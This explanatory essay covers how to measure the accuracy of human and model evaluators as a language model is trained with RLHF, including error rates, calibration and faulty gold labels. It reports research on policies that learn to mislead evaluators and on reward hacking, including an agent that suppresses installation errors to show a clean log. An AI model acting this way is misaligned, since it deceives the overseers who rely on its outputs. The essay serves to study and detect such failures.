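# Measuring how accurately humans and models judge a language model's outputs as it is trained

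## Why an evaluator's accuracy can change while a model is being trained

A language model first learns to write by predicting text. Its developers then train it further on judgments of its outputs, made by an evaluator that is either a person or a second model standing in for a person. Both kinds of evaluator make mistakes. Training on the judgments changes the outputs that the evaluator has to judge next, so an error rate measured at the start of a training run may be badly wrong by the end. Tracking the evaluator's accuracy therefore means estimating its error rate repeatedly during training, each time on outputs from the current model.

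The best-known form of such training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to work that two groups introduced independently in 2011. RLHF infers the goal from people's judgments because a formula for good behaviour is hard to write down.

### One question through the training loop

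Suppose a language model in training, which researchers call the policy, is asked to write a program that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value of the sorted list, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even number of items. The policy will answer this question and many others during training.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the run in three steps. First, the developers train the policy to imitate example answers. Next, they draw two median programs from this starting policy, show both to a person and record which one the person prefers. They use many such choices, over many questions, to train a reward model, which gives any output a score. If two programs score $r_1$ and $r_0$, the reward model estimates the chance that a person prefers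 the first as $\sigma(r_1 - r_0)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The estimate is one half when the scores are equal and close to one when the first program's score is much higher.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the policy writes a program, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring programs more likely. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the starting one. The penalty keeps the outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. Developers periodically save a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint. Nobody has to look at any programs during this step. People judged the starting policy's programs earlier, and the reward model extrapolates from those judgments.

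A model judge is a language model that takes the question and one program and returns a verdict, often after writing out its reasoning. Developers can use one in place of the person or the reward model, or to check the policy afterwards.

### Three rewards that can come apart

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities that are loosely called "the reward". The oracle reward, $R^*$, is true correctness, which usually takes several experts without a time limit to establish. The human reward, $R^{\text{human}}$, is one person's judgment made in limited time. The training reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, is the cheap automatic score that the algorithm maximises.

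In their programming experiment, for example, a program counted as correct if it passed every unit test for its problem, about 34 on average. A unit test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. Human evaluators had ten minutes, and in a pilot they wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate these evaluators, Wen and colleagues set the training reward to 1 for any program that passed the two simplest tests and to 0 otherwise.

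Suppose the two simplest tests for the median question are the lists 3, 1, 2 and 4, 9, 7. The human evaluator also tries one list of five items, and the full set of tests includes lists of even length.

| Program | True correctness | Human verdict | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the middle item without sorting | Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Sorts, then always returns the second item | Wrong | Wrong | 1 |
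| Sorts, then returns one middle item even for even lengths | Wrong | Correct | 1 |
| Correct, but in tangled code that the evaluator misreads | Correct | Wrong | 1 |

A program that always returns the second item exploits only the automatic reward, so developers who read a few outputs will notice it and can discard it. The program that ignores even lengths also fools the human evaluator, so spot checks by similar people will not reveal it. In the experiment, the training reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as two humans' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Human verdicts correlated less closely with true correctness, at 0.49.

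### Why a fixed test set says little

Suppose the starting policy writes 200 programs to compute the median of a list, and 100 are correct. Of the wrong ones, 80 don't sort the list and 20 mishandle lists of even length. An evaluator who tests only odd-length lists rejects the 80 and approves the 20. The false positive rate, meaning the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator judges correct, is 20%. Training then fixes most of the sorting mistakes, so a later checkpoint writes 170 correct programs, 10 that don't sort and 20 that mishandle even lengths. The evaluator, still testing only odd-length lists, now approves 20 of the 30 wrong programs, or 67%. Developers who had kept scoring the evaluator on the original 200 programs would still have measured 20%.

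An evaluator's accuracy depends on both the evaluator and the source of the outputs it judges. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines a reward model's accuracy as its agreement with the true ranking of output pairs from a stated distribution. During RLHF, the reward model scores only on-policy outputs, which are those the current policy generates, so its accuracy on a benchmark of other outputs can be misleading. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the mismatch between a reward model's prediction quality on the distribution the comparison data came from and its prediction quality on the optimized policy's distribution.

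Collecting more of the original data does not close this gap, as Ackermann and colleagues show with a short argument. Write $L_i(\theta)$ for the average prediction loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on outputs from the policy at stage $i$, with the starting policy as stage 1. Unlimited labels on the starting policy's outputs lead to the parameters $\theta^\circ$ that minimise $L_1$. Training at stage $i$ needs the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise $L_i$, and by definition

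$$L_i(\theta^\circ) \geq L_i(\theta^*).$$

The outputs used to train a reward model typically match the policy's outputs only at the first update. The argument that this mismatch affects accuracy assumes that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human judgment exactly, so any fit is a compromise that favours the outputs the starting policy produced often. A reward model able to represent human judgment perfectly would avoid the problem, but no such model exists.

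Researchers saw this effect before they applied RLHF to chatbots. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) reports experiments on Atari games in which the reward predictor learned only from comparisons gathered at the beginning of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to extremely long volleys.

### Four causes of change

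The problems may get harder during training, because developers tend to move on from questions that the policy has mastered. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models answer questions from 12 benchmarks with known answers, and then had each model judge the answers of all 15. On harder problems, the judges accepted a smaller share of the correct answers, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend. The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared the answer with their own solution. In the hard group, the judge's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct answer. Harder questions should therefore mainly raise a model judge's false negative rate, which is the share of correct outputs that it judges wrong. The experiment did not test whether people err in the same direction.

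The remaining errors may get subtler, as in the median arithmetic above. Zhou and colleagues found a large effect of this kind with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. Its false positive rate on wrong mathematics answers was 32% when they came from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% when they came from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The answers were to a common pool of problems that every model had got wrong at least once. Strong models' errors are harder to detect because these models tend to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, whereas weak models contradict themselves partway through an answer.

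Neither of these causes requires any pressure to mislead. Nobody in the experiment trained an answering model against a judge, and a policy that improves at its task will stop making obvious errors before subtle ones. The evidence is limited, though, because the experiment compared different models rather than checkpoints of one policy, and all of them had already gone through instruction tuning, which may have included training on human preferences.

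Training may also favour outputs that the evaluator scores highly, whether or not they are correct. The median program that ignores even lengths earns the same training reward as a correct one, so training does not push the model to replace it. If the extra rule for even lengths sometimes causes a crash, the incomplete program scores higher on average, and the model produces it more often. With a learned reward model, the result is overoptimization, where the score keeps rising after true quality has stopped improving.

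Counting the wrong programs that the evaluator approves does not reliably distinguish pressure to please the evaluator from errors becoming subtler. Such pressure would raise the count, which stayed at 20 in the example above, but the count can also rise without it. A program that forgets to sort may also lack the rule for even lengths. Once training fixes the sorting, only the less obvious error remains, and the evaluator may approve the program.

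Changing the reward is a cleaner way to check whether evaluators err more because the reward is flawed or because the model has improved. Wen and colleagues reported that human false positive rates rose after RLHF, though a later re-examination disputes this. When they instead trained policies directly on true correctness, the false positive rate rose far less, which suggests that the flawed reward matters more than improvement itself. I would put less weight on the question-answering half of this check, because the reward there covered only the choice of answer, and the accompanying arguments were so unconvincing that evaluators often marked themselves unsure.

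Finally, evaluators may change as they tire or improve with practice. Wen and colleagues let each evaluator see a question only once, because seeing it again might make it easier to judge, and did not tell evaluators which policy had written the output. Evaluators spent 558 seconds on a program from the trained policy and 540 on one from the starting policy, so reduced effort does not explain the higher error rate on the trained policy's programs.

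Reward models change when developers retrain them. Kaufmann and colleagues consider this an advantage of RLHF, since the reward can then follow the policy as it shifts. Ackermann and colleagues retrain their reward model at intervals without new labels. They weight each old comparison by the probability that the current policy would produce that pair of outputs, divided by the probability that the starting policy would. This should make the reward model more accurate on current outputs. However, scores from two checkpoints may then come from different reward models, so a difference between the scores can reflect changes in both the policy and the reward model.

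### Rewarding the appearance of success

Training a model to please an evaluator can do harm even when the evaluator is careful. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove this in *When Your AIs Deceive You* for an evaluator who weighs the evidence sensibly but sees only part of what happened. In their model, an agent's run is a sequence of states $s$, and the evaluator sees only observations of it, such as a log. The evaluator forms a belief about which runs could have produced each log, and tends to prefer the log with the higher expected value under that belief. Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a run and $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$ the value it appears to have. The developers want the policy with the highest $J$, the average of $G$ over the policy's runs. Standard RLHF treats the preferences as if the evaluator had seen everything, so even with unlimited comparisons it selects the policy with the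 highest $J_{\text{obs}}$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ over those runs.

Lang and colleagues work through the example of an agent that installs software, including CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for computing on graphics cards. The agent can skip CUDA, install it normally, or install it with error messages suppressed. A normal installation prints an error if it fails, but a failed installation with errors suppressed leaves the same log as skipping CUDA. An evaluator who thinks concealment is unlikely assumes from the clean log that the agent skipped CUDA, and rates that log above one with an error. RLHF then favours suppressing errors. In simulations, the agent switched to ordinary logging at exactly the level of evaluator suspicion that Lang and colleagues had calculated.

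The general proof rests on two error terms. The overestimation error of a run is $E^+ = \max(0, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$ and the underestimation error is $E^- = \max(0, G - G_{\text{obs}})$. One minus the other is $G_{\text{obs}} - G$, so over all of a policy's runs

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \overline{E}^+ - \overline{E}^-,$$

where the bars denote averages. Now compare the policy that RLHF selects with the truly best one, supposing that neither is also optimal by the other's standard. The selected policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$. The left side is therefore larger for it, and either overestimation has gone up or underestimation has gone down. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation. The second they call overjustification, because the policy gives up true value to make its work visible. An agent might, for instance, print a long log that the evaluator would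 rather not read, only to prove that a normally silent installation took place.

When each answer is either right or wrong and the evaluator either approves or rejects it, $J_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of outputs the evaluator approves and $J$ is the share that are correct. The approval gap is the difference between them. If approval rises while correctness stays level, the evaluator's false positive rate has risen or its false negative rate has fallen, but the gap alone doesn't show which. The gap can therefore widen even when the evaluator has become better at recognising correct answers.

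The theorem compares two ideal endpoints and does not describe the path between checkpoints. It also assumes a single evaluator with fixed values, no memory and, most importantly here, a belief that does not depend on the policy. Lang and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner who knew the policy exactly would get the policy's average value right, with $J_{\text{obs}} = J$, but real evaluators don't know the policy exactly. Their belief about what a clean log means may fit a starting policy that rarely suppresses errors, but it becomes less accurate as suppression becomes more common. More feedback from the same evaluator may not correct this. A successful installation leaves the same log with or without suppression, so no number of comparisons can separate the two cases, and the correct verdict has to come from someone who can see the whole run.

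## Choosing the error measure

An evaluator's error rate is the share of its verdicts that disagree with the gold labels, the verdicts that researchers treat as correct. It counts two kinds of mistake: accepting incorrect outputs and rejecting correct ones. Because the proportions of the two change as training improves the language model, the error rate can fall while the evaluator is getting worse.

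### Measures for approve-or-reject verdicts

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator judges 1,000 outputs from checkpoint A, of which 500 are correct. It approves 450 of the correct outputs and rejects 50. It approves 150 of the wrong outputs and rejects 350. The false positive rate (FPR) is 150 out of 500, or 30%, and the false negative rate (FNR) is 50 out of 500, or 10%.

Now let $c$ be the share of outputs that are correct. Wrong outputs make up $1-c$ of the total and the evaluator approves a fraction FPR of them, so wrongly approved outputs make up $(1-c)\,\text{FPR}$ of the total. In the same way, wrongly rejected outputs make up $c\,\text{FNR}$. No output belongs to both groups, so the error rate is the sum:

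$$\text{error rate} = (1-c)\,\text{FPR} + c\,\text{FNR}.$$

The evaluator approves a share $a = c(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-c)\,\text{FPR}$ of all outputs. Subtracting $c$ gives the approval gap:

$$\text{approval gap} = a - c = (1-c)\,\text{FPR} - c\,\text{FNR}.$$

The two kinds of mistake add up in the error rate and cancel in the approval gap. Dividing the wrongly approved outputs by all approved outputs gives one more measure:

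$$\text{wrong share of approved outputs} = \frac{(1-c)\,\text{FPR}}{a}.$$

Papers differ on which verdict counts as positive. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) discusses judges that look for safety violations. There, a positive verdict means that the judge found a violation, and a missed violation is a false negative. Many papers also report the complements of error rates. When approval is the positive verdict, sensitivity (or recall) is $1-\text{FNR}$, specificity is $1-\text{FPR}$, and precision is one minus the share of approved outputs that are wrong.

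### Why the overall error rate misleads

At a later checkpoint B, 80% of outputs are correct. The evaluator still rejects 10% of the correct ones, but it now approves 50% of the wrong ones.

| Measure | Question | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | What share of wrong outputs does the evaluator approve? | 30% | 50% |
| False negative rate | What share of correct outputs does it reject? | 10% | 10% |
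| Error rate | What share of all verdicts are wrong? | 20% | 18% |
| Approval gap | By how much does approval overstate correctness? | 10 points | 2 points |
| Wrong share of approved outputs | How likely is an approved output to be wrong? | 25% | 12% |

The error rate is $(0.5 \times 30\%) + (0.5 \times 10\%) = 20\%$ at A and $(0.2 \times 50\%) + (0.8 \times 10\%) = 18\%$ at B. The false positive rate has a weight of 0.5 in the first sum and 0.2 in the second. If the evaluator's two rates had stayed the same, its error rate at B would have been 14%, so the improvement in the policy removed six points and the rise in false positives added four. At B the false positive rate could reach 60% before the error rate returned to 20%. With a policy that is 90% correct, the evaluator could approve every wrong output and still have an error rate of 19%.

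The approval gap shrinks because false rejections offset false approvals. The gap is zero when $c = \text{FPR}/(\text{FPR}+\text{FNR})$. Approval overstates correctness when $c$ is below this threshold and understates it when $c$ is above. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the threshold for model judges and illustrates it with an example that has the same error rates as checkpoint A, which put the threshold at 75%. B's rates put it at 83%, close to the 80% of outputs that are actually correct. At these rates, a policy with 83% correct outputs would show no gap, even though the evaluator would approve half of its wrong outputs.

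The fall in the share of approved outputs that are wrong benefits anyone who uses only approved outputs. Out of every 1,000 outputs, the evaluator wrongly approves 150 at A and 100 at B. This improvement comes from the policy, which makes fewer mistakes for the evaluator to miss. If the evaluator had not changed, the share would have fallen further, to about 8%.

Youden's $J$ combines the two rates without using the share correct:

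$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}.$$

Youden's $J$ is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that guesses at random, and it falls from 0.6 at A to 0.4 at B. Balanced accuracy gives the same information on a more familiar scale. It is the average of the share of correct outputs approved and the share of wrong outputs rejected, which equals $(J+1)/2$, and it falls from 80% to 70%. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for choosing between judges, because if a judge has the same error rates on two models, the difference it measures between them is $J$ times the true difference. In one of their cases, only 8.3% of responses contained a violation. Plain accuracy was higher for a judge that found 57% of the violations than for one that found 76%, while balanced accuracy was higher for the second judge.

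$J$ also matters for training. The judge approves a correct output with probability $1-\text{FNR}$ and a wrong one with probability FPR, so $J$ is how much more reward a correct output earns on average. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of automatic checkers used in reinforcement learning, Gupta and Joshi (2026) use $J$ as the factor by which checker errors shrink the learning signal. They assume that these errors depend only on whether the output is correct.

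Still, $J$ should not replace the two rates. Of two evaluators with the same $J$, one can make mostly false negatives and the other mostly false positives, and these errors may not be equally harmful. Gupta and Joshi cite a code-generation experiment with artificial random errors at $J = 0.3$. The policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with no errors.

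Separate rates remove the effect of how many outputs are wrong, but they still depend on which outputs are wrong, as the median programs showed. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge two other models' answers to biology questions. The judge's $J$ was 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

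Reusing rates from an earlier checkpoint can therefore bias an estimate of the policy's own progress. Solving the formula for $a$ gives the share of correct outputs, $c = (a - \text{FPR})/J$. At checkpoint B the evaluator approves 82% of outputs, so using checkpoint A's rates gives $(0.82-0.30)/0.6$, or 87% correct, when the true figure is 80%. Fiedler found a case in which sharing rates between two models made the better model look worse, and the interval excluded the true value.

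Even an accurate false positive rate is only an average over wrong outputs. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the chance of false approval as a property of each wrong output that varies across a particular model's errors. For example, an evaluator could have a false positive rate of 50% on each of two policies. If every wrong output from the first policy has an even chance of approval, requiring a second, independent approval from the same evaluator would cut the rate to 25%. The rate for the second policy would stay at 50% if half of its wrong outputs always pass and the other half never do.

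### Comparing only the questions that both checkpoints get wrong

The starting policy and the trained policy make their mistakes on different questions, which makes their false positive rates harder to compare. Wen and colleagues therefore computed the rate only on questions that both policies had answered wrongly.

Suppose A and B each answer the same 1,000 questions once. A gets 500 wrong. B gets 200 wrong, including 150 that A also got wrong.

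| Questions | Number | Approved at A | Approved at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A is wrong | 350 | 70 (20%) | – |
| Both are wrong | 150 | 80 (53%) | 80 (53%) |
| Only B is wrong | 50 | – | 20 (40%) |
| All wrong outputs | – | 150 of 500 (30%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

The evaluator does equally well at both checkpoints on the shared questions. The overall rate of missed mistakes rises from 30% to 50% because training removed the mistakes that the evaluator caught most easily. Developers who want to know what share of the current policy's mistakes the evaluator will miss need the 50% figure. The shared questions are the better guide to whether wrong answers to the same question have become more convincing.

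The shared subset over-represents hard questions, because questions that both checkpoints get wrong tend to be harder than those that only the first gets wrong. In the example, the 53% on the subset is far above the 30% for all of A's mistakes. It is unclear how large this selection bias is in practice. It may be small for model judges, whose false positive rates showed no clear trend with difficulty in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

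The subset also leaves out the 50 questions that only B gets wrong. I worry about this omission more than about difficulty. A flawed reward can teach a policy to replace a correct answer with a wrong one that looks better, and these replacements would appear only among those 50 questions.

Chance also affects which questions enter the subset. If each policy answers once, a question that each gets wrong half the time has a one-in-four chance of being included. Sampling more answers helps, and Zhou and colleagues drew 64 per question from every model. But the set of questions that all checkpoints get wrong shrinks as checkpoints are added, and choosing a new subset for each pair of checkpoints makes the pairs hard to compare.

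The error-rate formula above cannot combine a rate measured on a subset of questions with figures for all questions. Wen and colleagues first sampled 200 questions, half that both policies got right and half that both got wrong, and then 50 on which the policies differed. They reweighted the answers to estimate correctness, approval and the error rate on the full distribution of questions, but their false positive rate covers only the questions that both policies got wrong.

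### Measures for scores

A reward model returns a score, so it has no false positive rate until someone chooses a threshold for approval. Researchers usually test it on pairs instead. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred output gets the higher score. For $N$ pairs, with $y_i^c$ the preferred and $y_i^r$ the rejected answer to question $x_i$, it is

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[R(x_i, y_i^c) > R(x_i, y_i^r)\big],$$

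where $R$ is the score and the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if not. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, also reports a stricter version in which the preferred answer must beat three rejected ones at once. That is closer to what happens when a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

A reward model's accuracy on pairs depends on how far apart the two outputs are in quality. The share of correct outputs doesn't affect it, because every pair contains one preferred and one rejected output. Suppose a score equals an output's true quality plus an independent random error, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The difference between two errors has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so the reward model ranks a pair with quality gap $d$ correctly with probability $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal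 distribution. The same reward model would therefore rank 64% of pairs correctly if the gap were 0.5 and 92% if it were 2.

Real reward models show this pattern. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) used ten reward models to score the two responses in each pair, then averaged the score gap across the models. The larger the average gap, the more often the data's preference labels agreed with GPT-4's.

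Noise in human choices also limits how accurate a reward model can be. Under the preference formula $\sigma(r_1 - r_0)$, a reward model with exactly the right scores would match only 62% of choices at a score gap of 0.5 and 88% at a gap of 2. So if a policy's outputs become more alike during training, accuracy on pairs of those outputs will fall even if the reward model is as precise as before.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well scores separate correct outputs from wrong ones. The curve plots the share of correct outputs approved against the false positive rate as the approval threshold moves. Its area equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores above a randomly chosen wrong one:

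$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{correct}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{correct}} = s_{\text{wrong}}).$$

AUROC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation. For an evaluator that only approves or rejects, AUROC equals balanced accuracy, so it is 0.8 at A and 0.7 at B.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same while accuracy at the threshold used in practice falls. Suppose two correct outputs score 0.6 and 0.8, two wrong ones score 0.3 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.5. At the next checkpoint, every score is 0.15 higher. AUROC is still 1, but the wrong output that scored 0.4 now scores 0.55 and passes, which raises the false positive rate from zero to 50%.

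The choice of which outputs to pool also matters for reward models trained on comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the training loss depends only on score differences between answers to the same question. A reward model may therefore score every answer to one question higher than every answer to another for no meaningful reason, which would lower its AUROC over all questions. Measuring ranking within each question avoids this. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured ranking within groups of eight answers to one problem, because their training algorithm learns from differences inside each group.

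### Measures for stated probabilities

Some evaluators give a probability that the output is correct. If $p_i$ is the probability for output $i$, and $z_i$ is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, the Brier score over $n$ outputs is

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - z_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. If an output's true chance of being correct is $q$, an evaluator that states a probability of $p$ gets an expected score of $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is lowest at $p = q$. An evaluator therefore minimizes its expected score by stating the probability it believes, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

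Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone, meaning the match between stated probabilities and how often the evaluator is right. Researchers sort the outputs into bins by stated probability; Agnihotri and Kapoor use ten of equal width. In bin $b$, with $n_b$ outputs, they compare the average probability $\bar p_b$ with the share correct $\bar z_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar p_b - \bar z_b\big|.$$

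A constant guess can score perfectly on calibration error. If an evaluator assigns 80% to every output at checkpoint B, all the outputs fall in one bin. The average probability and the share correct in that bin are both 80%, so the calibration error is zero. But the evaluator's AUROC is 0.5, because it gives correct and wrong outputs the same probability.

Unlike calibration error, the Brier score distinguishes the constant guess from a more informative evaluator. Suppose an evaluator assigns 95% to three quarters of the outputs at checkpoint B and 35% to the rest, and the outputs in each group are correct that often. Both it and the constant guess have zero calibration error, but its Brier score is 0.09, compared with 0.16 for the constant guess. However, the Brier score also depends on the base rate. Always guessing the share correct, $c$, scores $c(1-c)$, which falls from 0.25 at A to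 0.16 at B with no gain in skill. A falling Brier score therefore indicates a better evaluator only if it falls relative to $c(1-c)$.

The counterpart to the approval gap here is the average stated probability minus the share correct, which Agnihotri and Kapoor track throughout training. Overconfidence on some outputs can cancel underconfidence on others in this difference, but the calibration error counts both when they fall in different bins.

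These measures need probabilities that evaluators had a reason to state honestly. Wen and colleagues let people choose a confidence of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% that an output was correct. For programs, a right verdict earned \$9 at full confidence (0 or 100%) and \$4 at partial confidence (25 or 75%). A wrong verdict earned \$1 at full confidence and \$2 at partial confidence, and "unsure" (50%) also earned \$2. Someone who thinks their verdict is 60% likely to be right can expect \$5.80 from claiming full confidence and \$3.20 from claiming partial confidence. Full confidence has the highest expected payment even when the verdict is only 50% likely to be right. Wen and colleagues meant the scheme to discourage "unsure", and they warn against reading the answers as true probabilities.

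They also counted an output as approved only when the evaluator's confidence was above 50%, so "unsure" counted as a rejection. This lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate. If a later checkpoint leaves more people unsure about its wrong outputs, the evaluators will appear to catch more mistakes.

### Which measures to report together

When evaluators approve or reject each output, a study should report the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the share of outputs that are correct at every checkpoint, along with the four underlying counts and an uncertainty interval around each rate. If anyone will act on approvals, it should also report the share of approved outputs that are wrong. It can include the error rate and the approval gap, but neither should be the main result. If evaluators can answer "unsure", the share who did so should have its own column.

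A study that compares two checkpoints should report the false positive rate on all wrong outputs and the rate on questions that both checkpoints get wrong. It should also report how many questions both checkpoints get wrong and how many only the later one gets wrong.

For a reward model, researchers should report within-question AUROC with the false positive rate at the threshold in use, if there is one. They should break down pairwise accuracy by how far apart the outputs are, preferably as judged by something other than the reward model's own scores. For stated probabilities, they should report the Brier score and calibration error alongside the Brier score obtained by always guessing the share of outputs that are correct at that checkpoint.

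## Obtaining correct labels for outputs the evaluator may misjudge

Every measure of an evaluator's accuracy depends on gold labels, which can themselves be wrong. Whoever supplies the labels may misjudge the same outputs as the evaluator. Developers can get labels from exact checks, better-informed people or stronger models, or they can plant known errors in the outputs. The choice affects how often the labels are wrong and whether their errors overlap with the evaluator's.

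### How wrong gold labels distort the result

Suppose the evaluator is wrong about a share $e$ of outputs, the gold label is wrong about a share $g$, and both are wrong about a share $b$. If the only possible verdicts are "correct" and "wrong", the evaluator and the gold label disagree when exactly one of them is mistaken. The measured disagreement is therefore

$$d = (e-b) + (g-b) = e + g - 2b.$$

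Suppose the evaluator is wrong on 10% of outputs and the gold label on 5%. If their errors are independent, the share of outputs on which both are wrong, $b$, is 0.5%, and the measured disagreement is 14%. If the evaluator shares every gold error, $b$ is 5% and the measured disagreement is 5%.

Correcting a measured error rate requires knowing the gold labels' error rate and how often the evaluator and the gold labels are wrong on the same outputs. If their errors are independent, the evaluator's true error rate is $e = (d-g)/(1-2g)$, where $d$ is the measured error rate and $g$ is the gold labels' error rate. With $g$ = 5%, this formula recovers the true 10% from a measured 14%, but gives zero for a measured 5%. If the overlap is unknown, $e$ could be anywhere between $|d-g|$ and $d+g$, which is 0 to 10% for a measured 5%. More labels from the same source would not narrow that range.

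The overlap between the evaluator's errors and the gold-label errors can also change during training. If the policy's later mistakes are harder for everyone to see, the evaluator might be wrong on 15% of outputs and the gold labels wrong on 10%, with the evaluator also wrong wherever the gold label is. Measured disagreement would then be 5%, down from 14% at the earlier checkpoint, where the errors were independent, even though both error rates had risen.

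Gold-label errors that are independent of the evaluator's errors can instead cause a false alarm. Suppose unit tests reject 5% of correct programs and never pass a wrong one. The policy improves from 50% to 90% correct, while the evaluator's actual false positive rate stays at 30% and its actual false negative rate stays at 10%.

| Out of 1,000 programs | 50% correct | 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
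| Truly wrong | 500 | 100 |
| Correct, but labelled wrong | 25 | 45 |
| Labelled wrong and approved by the evaluator | 172.5 | 70.5 |
| Measured false positive rate | 33% | 49% |

The measured rate rises by 16 points although the evaluator has not changed. At the later checkpoint, 31% of the programs labelled wrong are actually correct, and the evaluator correctly approves most of them.

### Answer keys and unit tests

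Exact checks take little effort to repeat at every checkpoint, since most of the work is in writing them. Wen and colleagues took their programming labels from tests that people had designed without a time limit. Their reading questions came from QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages whose answers had each been settled by three to five untimed readers. However, an answer key covers only the final choice, so an output that gave the right option but supported it with an invented quotation still counted as correct.

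Tests can also be wrong, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. A model sees a problem's description and the existing code, and its change counts as correct only if it passes hidden tests. The problems had already been screened in 2024, when three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates to select the 500.

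In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI examined 138 of these problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws. In 35.5% the tests required particular implementation details, in 18.8% they required features missing from the description, and 5.1% had other flaws. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description didn't mention, so valid solutions that used another name failed. Another problem described one fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.

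OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the flawed share would be about 16%. But a similar selection happens during training. As a policy learns to solve the sound problems, a growing share of its remaining failures comes from faulty tests. An evaluator that correctly approves the solutions these tests reject will appear to have a rising false positive rate, as in the table above.

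Faulty tests may also affect checkpoints differently. OpenAI found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for some problems, which suggests that this material was in the training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model recalled release notes that named a parameter the tests required but the task description omitted. A later checkpoint trained on such details can pass tests that reject equally good work from an earlier one.

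OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, a later audit found that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken.

Developers can reduce the damage by having an expert inspect outputs that the evaluator approved and the tests rejected. But inspecting only disagreements misses the errors that the evaluator and the tests share. The expert also needs to inspect a random sample of the agreements, because that is the only way to estimate $b$.

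### More time, more information and specialist knowledge

Where no exact check exists, developers can give the labeller advantages that the evaluator lacks, such as extra time, which matters a great deal for long texts. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little to read a story of about 5,000 words. These participants chose the right answer out of four 48.6% of the time, while the published figure for untimed readers is 93.5%. The groups were different, so time may not account for the whole gap. Wen and colleagues consider panels of untimed experts too expensive for labelling at scale.

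Showing evaluators possible faults can also help them label outputs correctly. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based model, to point out problems in answers. They ran it on ChatGPT training examples that a human labeller had rated "flawless", and asked people to review those in which it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers judged that CriticGPT had found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings to 6%.

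The difference between 24% and 6% probably overstates how much a critique helps a reviewer, because reviewers in the first group saw only answers that CriticGPT had already flagged. CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did, and a labeller who believes them will reject correct outputs.

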